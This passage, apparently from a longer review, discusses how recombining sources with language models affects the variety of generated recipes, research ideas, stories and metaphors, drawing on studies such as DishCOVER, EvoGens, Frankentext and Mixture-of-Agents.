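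1. GPT-4o converts each recipe into a tree, with ingredients at the tips of the branches and actions, such as chopping or baking, where branches meet.
2. A program finds the smallest set of changes that would turn one tree into the other, and picks a random point partway through.
3. The program removes ingredients whose flavours clash, then ranks the trees by how rarely their ingredients and actions occur together.
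4. GPT-4o turns the highest-ranked trees back into written recipes.

One stopping point between a lasagna and a chocolate pie, for example, is a chocolate lasagna with basil. The system is recombining whole parts rather than blending them, because a recipe either contains chocolate or doesn't. Making the fewest possible changes also tends to match parts that play similar roles, so whipped cream from the pie is likely to end up as a topping on the lasagna.

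The researchers compared DishCOVER with direct requests to GPT-4o on two tasks, and had people who cook rate the recipes.

| Task | System | Average similarity | Judged sensible | Novelty of sensible recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine two given dishes | DishCOVER | 0.39 | 80% | 3.53 |
| Combine two given dishes | GPT-4o | 0.66 | 82% | 3.15 |
| Invent any creative recipe | DishCOVER | 0.40 | 85% | 3.61 |
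| Invent any creative recipe | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 98% | 3.14 |

DishCOVER's recipes were much more varied than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o's were more often sensible when it was free to invent any recipe. GPT-4o also used some ingredients far more often than the original recipes did. Smoked paprika, for example, was in 56% of its recipes, compared with about 0.4% of the originals. DishCOVER used ingredients about as often as the originals did.

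But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining. For each pair of dishes, DishCOVER drew on 30 recipes per dish, produced up to 5,600 trees and kept the five most novel. GPT-4o wasn't given such varied source material, and its outputs weren't selected for novelty. The lack of material can't be the whole explanation, because Mizrahi and colleagues found that GPT-4o kept repeating the same arrangements even when they gave it specific recipes to combine. Picking DishCOVER's trees at random would show how much of the variety came from selection.

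### Choosing parents that are far apart

If two sources are nearly identical, swapping parts between them changes little. Some systems therefore deliberately pair sources that differ. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGens*, did this with research ideas. Their system starts from a published paper and ten related ones, and GPT-4o-mini writes ideas with a title, motivation, description, method and rationale. Each of three rounds then has three steps:

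1. **Mutation:** The model revises every idea using newly retrieved papers. It searches close to the topic for the best ideas and further afield for the worst.
2. **Crossover:** The program groups ideas by their embeddings and takes the highest-scoring idea from each group. It pairs each of these with the most distant one still available, and the model combines them.
3. **Selection:** The program groups the new ideas by their embeddings and keeps the best from each group.

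The researchers then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. In the table, novelty is the share of ideas whose similarity to every reference paper is below 0.4, and diversity is the share whose similarity to every other idea is below 0.8.

| Version | Novelty | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Random pairs | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| No crossover | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Same search instructions for every idea | 0.06 | 0.51 |
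| Same search instructions and no crossover | 0.05 | 0.49 |

Pairing distant ideas made no difference to novelty and raised diversity by only 0.03, or about one idea in 40. Even this small gain may not come from distance, because the version with random pairs also used a different method to choose which ideas became parents. The results probably also vary somewhat between runs, since the system's usual settings scored 0.40 for novelty in one test and 0.38 in another. The varied search instructions contributed far more to novelty than distant pairing did. All of these scores are automatic, and no human experts judged the ideas.

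Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) tested distance more directly in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*. They asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for everyday products. Some had to borrow a property from a randomly assigned source, such as a cactus for a backpack, while others had to address an unmet need. Other people rated the ideas from 1 to 5.

Borrowing raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93, but gave the models no overall benefit. More distant pairs led to more original ideas from both people and models. For the two highest-rated models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, borrowing raised originality by 0.12 points in the most distant half of the pairs and by 0.24 in the most distant tenth. Close pairs sometimes led to dull ideas, as when both a person and a model combined a sneaker with a sofa by adding more cushioning.

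These ratings measure how original each idea was, not how much the ideas differed from one another. If every model responded to an octopus by putting suction pads on a car, each idea could be rated original even though the collection was repetitive. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) found that one in five concepts that a model invented for an item included at least two properties that another model had also invented.

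The best way to measure how much two texts differ also depends on the task. *PhaseEvo* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined prompts that led a model to make different mistakes, rather than prompts with different wording. Two prompts can be worded quite differently and still fail on the same questions, in which case combining them helps little.

### When the sources don't fit together

Some pairs are hard to combine sensibly. One participant in the product experiment proposed a green desk, inspired by a pickle, that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. It scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. Across all the ideas, originality and feasibility had a correlation of −0.74.

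The type of property borrowed matters as well as the distance. Liu and colleagues found that people tended to borrow a source's appearance, while models tended to borrow how it works. For a car inspired by a pickle, many people suggested bumpy green paint, but a model proposed capsules of brine that seal scratches. Among the most original tenth of the borrowed ideas, the models' were about as original as people's but scored 0.81 points higher for usefulness.

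*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* reports that models struggle to find an abstract idea that two sources share, which they need to combine the sources coherently. GPT-4o combined lentil soup with jam by adding a spoonful of jam to the soup. In EvoGens, increasing the number of parents from 30 to 40 lowered novelty from 0.38 to 0.31. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger group led to redundant or weakly related combinations, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

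### Combining, distance and selection

DishCOVER and EvoGens both combine sources and select among the results, and EvoGens also pairs distant parents. Their overall scores therefore can't show that combining by itself preserves variety. Four other pieces of evidence come closer to showing this.

The clearest example is another test with binary strings. Meyerson and colleagues generated random parents, listed them in a prompt, and measured the probability the model gave to each digit of a child. With more parents, these probabilities came closer to how often each digit appeared among the parents. A model that matches these frequencies is sampling from the parents, which on average preserves the variety in each position. The test involved no selection or deliberate pairing, but it used very simple texts.

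The EvoGens results are consistent with this. Diversity was 0.51 without crossover and 0.52 with crossover between random pairs, so combining ideas didn't make the collection more uniform or clearly add variety. In both versions, the program kept one idea from each group, which may have hidden a small loss of diversity.

In a third test, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025, *Frankentext*) gave models 1,500 random paragraphs from books and told them to write a story with 90% of its text copied from those paragraphs. Gemini 2.5 Pro copied about 75%. Its sets of three stories for the same prompt contained an average of 2.74 distinct kinds of content, compared with 1.76 when it wrote freely and 1.56 when it received relevant paragraphs but didn't have to copy them.

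This suggests that access to varied human writing isn't enough if the model can put everything in its own words. However, the relevant paragraphs were probably more alike than the random ones, which could explain some of the gap. A control made of jumbled fragments scored as well as the copied stories, so the measure can't distinguish interesting variety from nonsense.

The fourth is theoretical. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026) finds that crossover can maintain a population's diversity long enough for mutation (small random changes) to increase it. In this analysis, the effect depends on favouring parents that differ greatly from each other.

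How texts are selected can matter more than how they are combined. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) reports that a search that used language model crossover and selected only for quality covered less of the range of possible stories than a search that also selected for diversity.

The choice of parents can have a similar effect. In *EvoOtter* (2026), which combines tests designed to reproduce software bugs, 12.3% of candidates evolved into successful tests when chosen at random, compared with 6.1% when a language model chose them. The researchers suspect that the model favoured a narrow set of tests, leaving less variety to combine.

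Selecting for difference can also produce poor text. In the experiment with gloomy quotations, the program kept the most positive sentence at each distance from the original. At large distances, it often kept repetitive sentences unrelated to the quotation, such as "You are the best that ever happened to me!" repeated several times.

### Ghafouri's variance paradox

*The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) argues that a loss of variety could make recombination easier. Language models narrow the range of what people write, and people reinforce this by accepting fluent answers without much revision. Work within each field becomes more alike, but it also loses some of its jargon and becomes easier for outsiders to understand, so ideas can move between fields more easily. Ghafouri predicts that novelty will first fall and then rise, but only if people actively choose and rework what the models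 produce.

In one of Ghafouri's examples, an architect in Seoul borrows a support system from a design first conceived in Berlin. The borrowing is easy because AI tools have given both designs the same basic style.

A calculation shows when this could work. Suppose two fields have ten ideas each, and people understand both ideas well enough to combine them in only 10% of the 100 possible pairs. That gives ten usable pairs. If standardisation halves the number of ideas in each field but makes 80% of the remaining pairs usable, there are 5 × 5 × 0.8 = 20 usable pairs. If only three ideas survive in each field, there are at most nine, which is fewer than the original ten. Ghafouri accepts this limit and expects moderate standardisation to help, but extreme standardisation to destroy the material that people need.

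Some evidence supports parts of the argument. Liu and colleagues found that distant sources can make ideas more original. DishCOVER and EvoGens both put their sources into a standard format before combining them, which makes it easier to exchange parts. But these systems left the content varied, while AI rewriting may narrow it. Ghafouri also cites historical examples, such as printing, which created a shared body of fixed texts before the Scientific Revolution, but many other things changed in those centuries.

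The predicted recovery remains a conjecture. Ghafouri proposes experiments and long-term studies to test it, and states that the theory would be wrong if novelty fell and never recovered, or rose immediately without falling first. But the theory doesn't specify how long the recovery should take, so supporters could explain a continuing decline by saying the recovery hasn't started yet.

The role of human choice has slightly more support. In the storytelling networks, the mixed group of people and AI agents ended up the most diverse, but that experiment didn't test whether standardised writing helps ideas cross between fields.

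### How recombination breaks up a style

Even a system that preserves every feature can destroy a niche style, as the AAA and BBB example showed. The test with binary strings can't rule this out, because Meyerson and colleagues generated each digit of the parents independently. The parents therefore had no characteristic combinations for the model to lose.

Recombining parts could still lose the style of the break-up story. A system might put the school-leaver's contractions in one new story, the long breathless sentence in another and the word "reoccurring" in a third, so that none of the new stories would sound like the school-leaver.

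Copying longer passages preserves the style within each one, but the passages may not fit together. In one story from *Frankentext*, the narrator, an alien disguised as a baby at a daycare centre, describes having plastic surgery on another planet, then talks in a folksy voice about a violent baby nicknamed "Killer", and then makes a formal speech declaring independence from "the Naptime Tyranny". Readers found many of these stories inventive and funny, but complained of abrupt changes in tone. An automated judge rated 81% of Gemini's stories and 42% of GPT-5's as coherent, compared with 100% for both models when they wrote freely.

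Pham and colleagues found that Gemini wrote more coherent stories when it had to copy less. But it then supplied more of the wording itself, so the stories kept less of the original writers' styles.

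## Similar and varied pools of sources

Recombination can preserve only the differences that its sources contain. Sources can differ across the whole pool of writers, texts or models, or within an input set, meaning the particular texts that go into one output.

Suppose a magazine gives story ideas to 20 writers. If each writer gets a different idea, the pool is varied even though each writer has only one. If every writer gets the same five very different ideas, each writer's set is varied, but the sets are identical. Writers who pick one idea then have only five starting points among them, and writers who blend all five may start from much the same place.

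The magazine could also draw five ideas at random for each writer from a large, varied pool. If each writer picks one, the stories can be as varied as the pool, but if each writer averages all five, the stories will have only about a fifth of the pool's variance. The same thing happens when a system merges unrelated comments.

### Native and non-native writers

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether a varied pool of writers stays varied when the writers use AI. They recruited 644 people. About half were native English speakers, and the others had 34 different first languages. Each person wrote metaphors in English for four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class or living in a messy room. Each answer began "It feels like" and then explained why.

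There were three groups:

- **Alone:** People wrote without AI.
- **AI ideas:** GPT-4o suggested five metaphors with explanations, which people could use, change or ignore.
- **AI refinement:** People wrote their own metaphor first, and GPT-4o then suggested five explanations for it.

The researchers measured how similar each metaphor's embedding was to the average embedding of the other metaphors about the same experience in the same group. Lower similarity means more variety.

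| Writers | Alone | AI ideas | AI refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |
| Gap (before rounding) | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

Without AI, the non-native writers' metaphors were significantly more varied than the native writers' (p = 0.003). AI ideas made both groups' metaphors less varied, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.481). With AI ideas, the non-native writers' metaphors were less varied than the native writers' had been without AI.

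With AI ideas, the non-native writers' advantage may have vanished or stayed much the same. The gap was significant in one condition and not in the other, but that doesn't prove that it changed. In a direct test of the change, called an interaction test, the gap shrank by an estimated 0.015, which was not significant (p = 0.284). The 95% confidence interval runs from a widening of 0.013 to a shrinkage of 0.043.

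The metaphors in the refinement group were about as varied as those people wrote alone. However, GPT-4o helped only with the explanations, which the main measure left out, so the comparison was in effect between two groups of people who had both thought of their metaphors unaided.

When Dong and Yakura measured each metaphor together with its explanation, refinement raised similarity among native writers by 0.046 and AI ideas raised it by 0.028, but the difference between these increases was not significant. They interpret the refinement result as a shift in style, in which people's ideas stay diverse but they express them more similarly. That is plausible, but embeddings combine style and content. If one person compares a messy room to a jungle and another compares it to a shipwreck, both could accept an explanation about feeling overwhelmed, which would make their reasons more alike as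 well as their wording.

Non-native writers could also use the AI in their first language, and 84 of the 228 who had this option did so. Across the two AI groups, average similarity was 0.442 for native writers, 0.427 for non-native writers who used English and 0.421 for those who used their first language. The trend was significant, but non-native writers chose which language to use, so those who chose English may have differed in other ways from those who chose their first language.

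Another 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing how the writers had produced them. Non-native writers' unaided metaphors were rated about as highly as native writers', so their extra variety didn't come from weaker work. AI ideas raised native writers' ratings for novelty and surprise by almost five points out of 100. They also raised both groups' ratings for how well the metaphor and explanation worked by three to four points. Writers who want good ratings therefore have a reason to use AI ideas, which make the pool more uniform.

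### Simulating a varied group

A varied pool would be much easier to assemble if one model could imitate many different writers. To test this, Dong and Yakura gave three models a persona for each real participant, describing a person to imitate by details such as age, ethnicity, first language, education, income and politics. The models then did the same metaphor tasks.

Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, including the one in which people received AI ideas. The most varied simulated pool, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of the metaphors people wrote alone. Having some personas write in their first language and then translate increased variety, especially for GPT-4o mini, whose average similarity fell from 0.698 to 0.606. But Claude's average similarity with this method, 0.528, was still well above the highest human score. Raising the temperature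 to 2 made GPT-4o mini's metaphors even more varied, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

The task may have been particularly hard to simulate because it involved naming the worst film someone had seen or the most disgusting thing they had eaten, and the personas contained no such memories. Two people of the same age, income and first language may have had very different experiences.

Adding detail to a persona doesn't necessarily solve this. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) found that personas made the wording of models' answers more varied, especially for larger models, but that detailed personas helped barely more than brief ones. However, Wilkens's imaginary authors gave GPT-5's chapters more variety than human novels have, by a measure that covered content as well as wording.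 The type of detail may therefore matter more than the amount.

Combining ideas from several models is another option. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) describes a pool of 100 product ideas, 25 from each of four developers' models, that was almost as diverse as a human pool. Only 24% of the pairs of ideas in such a pool come from the same model, so the average difference between ideas depends mostly on how much the models differ from one another.

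Dong and Yakura argue that spreading users across different companies' models would not restore the lost variety, because those models give similar answers. But each of their simulated pools came from a single model, so their experiment doesn't test this claim. The two studies also used different tasks, and models may be better at inventing varied products than varied memories.

### Giving writers the same ideas or different ones

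A pool can also be the suggestions people receive. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Nearly nine in ten of those who could request an idea did.

Readers rated stories by people with access to five ideas 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful. A useful story was one that suited its audience and was likely to make a publishable book. But the stories also became more alike. Their average similarity to the other stories in their group, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 points with up to five.

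Doshi and Hauser describe these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among unaided stories. Similarity itself rose by only about 1%, since it was already about 90. The change is larger when measured as distance from the average story. With one idea, similarity rose from 89.96 to 90.83, so the distance fell from 10.04 to 9.17, or by about 9%.

The stories were also closer to the AI's ideas than unaided stories were, which suggests writers stayed close to the ideas they received. If everyone receives similar ideas, this will make the stories similar too. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2026) ran one of the original prompts 30 times and found the resulting plots had an average similarity of 90.99.

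Wan and Kalman then tried to make the pool more varied by having GPT-4o write 30 plots as each of ten personas, which combined traits such as cultural background, profession and style of thinking. Plots from the same persona had an average similarity of 87.41, compared with 82.93 for plots from different personas. The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose plots included learning to communicate with aliens through inflatable balloon animals. The least distinctive was Elena, a North American entrepreneur, perhaps because her background was closer to what the model writes by default.

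They gave random plots from this pool to a new group of writers and analysed 97 stories. The table shows how access to AI ideas changed the stories' similarity in each experiment.

| Ideas available | Doshi and Hauser | Wan and Kalman |
|---|---|---|
| One | +0.87 | −0.49 (not significant) |
| Up to five | +0.72 | −0.36 (not significant) |

The varied pool did not make the stories more alike. In one analysis of Wan and Kalman's data that compared every pair of stories, those written with one plot were significantly more varied than unaided stories (p = 0.019). A more cautious analysis, which used one average per story, found no significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.103).

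The experiment was small, but the gap between the two studies' estimates is larger than chance would usually produce. The cause is less clear. Wan and Kalman didn't give any of their own writers the uniform plots, so they compared their results with an earlier experiment that used different participants and a different model. They also asked each persona for 31 plots at once, while the uniform plots came from separate requests. Asking for several answers at once can increase variety even without personas.

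The five-plot group may also have lost some unusual stories, which the average wouldn't show. The most unusual story by an unaided writer had a similarity of 85.5 to the rest of its group, compared with 86.8 for the most unusual story in the five-plot group. The most typical stories were slightly less typical in the five-plot group, and the standard deviation of the scores fell from 2.4 to 1.3. With only 32 stories in each group, a few writers could have caused much of the change. But we would expect this pattern if AI ideas gave everyone a moderately unusual story.

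Wan and Kalman changed the variety of the pool and, in both experiments, the size of the input set. If writers had blended several plots from the varied pool, the five-plot stories should have been more alike than the one-plot stories. They were slightly more alike, but the difference was not significant. Writers may have picked one plot and ignored the others, or the experiment may have been too small to detect blending.

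### Choosing a set of personas

Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, compared two aims for choosing a varied collection of personas. Coverage means that most people in a larger population resemble at least one of the personas, and separation means that the personas are as far apart as possible. The table compares both with choosing personas at random.

| Selection method | Population close to a selected persona | Smallest distance between two selected personas |
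|---|---|---|
| Random | 59% | 13.7 |
| Coverage | 90% | 10.5 |
| Separation | 0.5% | 21.0 |

The most separated personas resembled almost nobody else in the population. A novelist looking for strange plots may not mind this. A council trying to anticipate residents' objections would do better with personas chosen for coverage, even though the separated set might score higher on average difference.

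Moon and colleagues also had a model create new personas by repeatedly altering the most isolated ones. When another model used these personas to suggest uses for everyday objects, such as a tin can, its answers were 78.8% more diverse than without personas, and 98.5% were still valid. Across their tests, more widely spread personas tended to produce more widely spread answers. However, the answers were scored by automated judges, and they didn't test whether the answers resembled those of the people the personas described.

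### When only some people use AI

In practice, a pool usually contains texts by people who use AI and people who don't. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for the diversity of such a pool, defined as the average difference between two texts picked at random. If a share x of people use AI:

diversity = (1 − x)² × D_H + x² × D_A + 2x(1 − x) × D_HA

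D_H is the average difference between two texts written without AI, D_A between two written with it, and D_HA between one of each. The terms in x are the chances of picking each kind of pair. At half adoption, for example, a quarter of pairs contain only unaided texts, a quarter contain only AI-assisted texts, and half contain one of each.

If D_H = 0.6, D_A = 0.5 and D_HA = 0.7, AI-assisted texts are more alike than unaided texts but also differ a lot from them.

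| Share using AI | Diversity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.600 |
| One third | 0.633 |
| Half | 0.625 |
| Two thirds | 0.600 |
| Everyone | 0.500 |

As more people use AI, diversity rises at first because each early user adds a text unlike most of the others. It peaks when a third of people use AI, and falls below the level of writing without AI once more than two thirds do. A study of early adoption could therefore find that AI increases diversity even though universal adoption would reduce it.

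Diversity rises at first only if D_HA is greater than D_H, because when x is very small, x² is negligible and the formula is approximately D_H + 2x(D_HA − D_H). If D_HA were 0.55 instead of 0.7, diversity would fall from the first user onward and would be 0.55 at half adoption.

Variety therefore depends on where the AI-assisted texts end up as well as how alike they are. If a model moves texts toward the middle of what people write, D_HA will tend to be low, and even a few users will reduce variety. A few users can instead increase variety if the model moves texts to a region of their own, as happened with the revised essays about self-driving cars.

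But this extra variety comes from the gap between the two groups, so it doesn't mean that AI users have kept their own styles. At half adoption, the example pool is more diverse than the human one, even if every AI-assisted text has lost its writer's voice.

The formula works whoever the AI users are, as long as the three D values come from the actual groups. Predictions become less reliable when researchers estimate those values from people assigned to use AI, because people who choose to use it may differ from those assigned to it. For instance, non-native writers, who contributed the most variety in Dong and Yakura's experiment, may have more reason than native writers to want help with English.

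Nguyen and colleagues tested this prediction by letting some participants choose whether to use AI. Between 50% and 67% did, depending on the type of help, and the diversity of their texts was within 0.03 of the prediction, on a scale where unaided writers score 1. However, the participants were proposing short scientific hypotheses, and people may choose differently when writing something more personal.

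The formula also describes only a single moment, and the ranking of groups by diversity can change over time. In the storytelling networks of *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), the AI-only network started out the most diverse, but the mixed network later overtook it.

### One model or several

Nguyen and colleagues compared ways of dividing work between people and AI. Participants proposed explanations for puzzling events, such as stars disappearing from the sky, or wrote very short stories containing three given words. Some worked with a single model, and others with a mixture of models that took on different personas.

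In a separate test, three people took batches of 20 hypotheses and grouped those that expressed the same idea. The table shows the average number of different ideas per batch and the embedding-based diversity score, with 1 as the level for people working alone.

| Source of the hypotheses | Different ideas | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| One model, copied unchanged | 1.8 | 0.33 |
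| Mixture, copied unchanged | 7.2 | 0.95 |
| People using one model's ideas | 7.7 | 0.98 |
| People using the mixture's ideas | 8.5 | 1.05 |

The mixture came close to the human level without any human contribution. When people wrote the final hypothesis themselves, even a single model's ideas did little harm. This differs from Dong and Yakura's result, perhaps because their participants received complete metaphors that they could submit unchanged, while participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study received only short phrases.

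The single model in this test was GPT-5.4, and the mixture contained ten other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. For their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues compared one model without personas, the same model with personas, and five models with personas. The table shows how much each step changed diversity when everyone used AI, as a share of the diversity among people working alone.

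| Division of work | Task | Adding personas | Adding more models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the AI's text | Hypotheses | +0.24 | +0.20 |
| Copying the AI's text | Stories | +0.31 | +0.15 |
| AI finalizes a person's draft | Hypotheses | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| AI finalizes a person's draft | Stories | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Person finalizes the AI's draft | Hypotheses | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Person finalizes the AI's draft | Stories | +0.09 | +0.05 |
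| Person writes from the AI's ideas | Hypotheses | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Person writes from the AI's ideas | Stories | +0.01 | +0.07 |

Personas and extra models increased variety most when people copied the AI's text, since the AI was then the only source of variety. They made little difference when people wrote from the AI's ideas, because people added variety themselves.

Using several models helped more than adding personas when AI finalized a person's draft, which is the case closest to rewriting. Different models may push texts in different directions, so the collection doesn't shift toward one model's style.

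However, a more varied collection isn't necessarily more faithful to its sources. Suppose ten stories each contain four contractions. If one model removes all the contractions from five stories and another doubles the number in the other five, the collection becomes more varied, but no story keeps its original style. Nguyen and colleagues prompted the model to change the draft freely, sometimes from the perspective of a persona such as a fan of crime novels. Some of the variety presumably came from the personas rather than the writers. A researcher would have to compare each final text with its own draft to find out how much.

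### Models trained on one another's output

Different models may become more alike if they learn from the same AI-written text. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having more models slows the damage. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, then repeated three steps:

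1. Each model trains on its share of the text.
2. Each model writes continuations of Wikipedia passages, producing as much text as it trained on.
3. A program shuffles all the new text together and divides it equally among the models for the next round.

After each round, the researchers measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text they hadn't trained on. The single model did best at first, because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly as it trained on its own output. The group of 16 started badly, since each model had only a sixteenth of the data, but improved over time. Averaged over ten rounds, the group of four did best.

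More models therefore don't always help. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds and with model size. When Hodel and West used a model nearly three times as large, 16 copies did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the AI-written text with real text in each round reduced the differences between groups, mainly by helping the single model.

The models also have to differ. A pair from two different families did better than two models from the same family. Adding more models trained on the same data did not prevent the deterioration. Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text that resembles its own, but another model's output may contain something the first model has lost. Dividing the text also leaves each model with less AI-written material to train on, which helps once that material becomes poor, although they found that this alone couldn't explain the results.

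Their experiment changed how varied the pool of models was. After the first round, this also affected the input sets, since each model's training data contained a mixture of all the models' writing. The experiment mainly measured how well the models predicted ordinary Wikipedia text, not how varied their own writing was, so a group could do well on average and still lose a rare topic or style. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the best number for today's models could be quite different.

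### Varied answers within one input set

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) directly varied how different the inputs were from one another. They studied systems in which several models answer the same question and another model merges the answers. These systems usually use different models, so that each can contribute something the others missed. Li and colleagues compared this with merging several answers from the best model, which vary because the model chooses words partly at random.

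On a test of following instructions, an automated judge compared each system's answers with GPT-4's. The best single model had a win rate of 53.1%, adjusted for answer length. Merging one answer from each of six models raised this to 59.1%, but merging six answers sampled from the best model raised it to 65.7%. The weakest of the six models had a win rate of only 25.4%, so the mixed set included some much poorer answers.

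Variety can still help. Li and colleagues tested more than 70 combinations of models and temperatures on questions about general knowledge, programming and mathematics, and estimated how the final accuracy depended on the answers' average accuracy and variety. Both helped, but accuracy mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in the answers' accuracy raised the final accuracy by 2.6 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for the same increase in variety.

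Mixing should therefore work best when the models are about equally good. In a test that combined all three subjects, with one specialist model for each, the best mixture beat six answers from the best all-round model by 0.35 points. But when Li and colleagues combined two models that scored nearly the same in general knowledge, the mixture reached 70.7%, while six answers from one of them reached 71.3%. In another experiment, they merged 30 answers from one model. Adding answers from a different model of similar ability raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding answers from a weaker one lowered it by more than 1.5%.

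These results come from models released in 2024, and most of the questions had one correct answer. Leaving out sources that are often wrong makes sense for such questions, but applying the same rule to public comments could do harm. If a system merged only the best-written comments on closing the high street, the summary might read better, but it could leave out an awkwardly written objection from the only resident who mentions wheelchairs.
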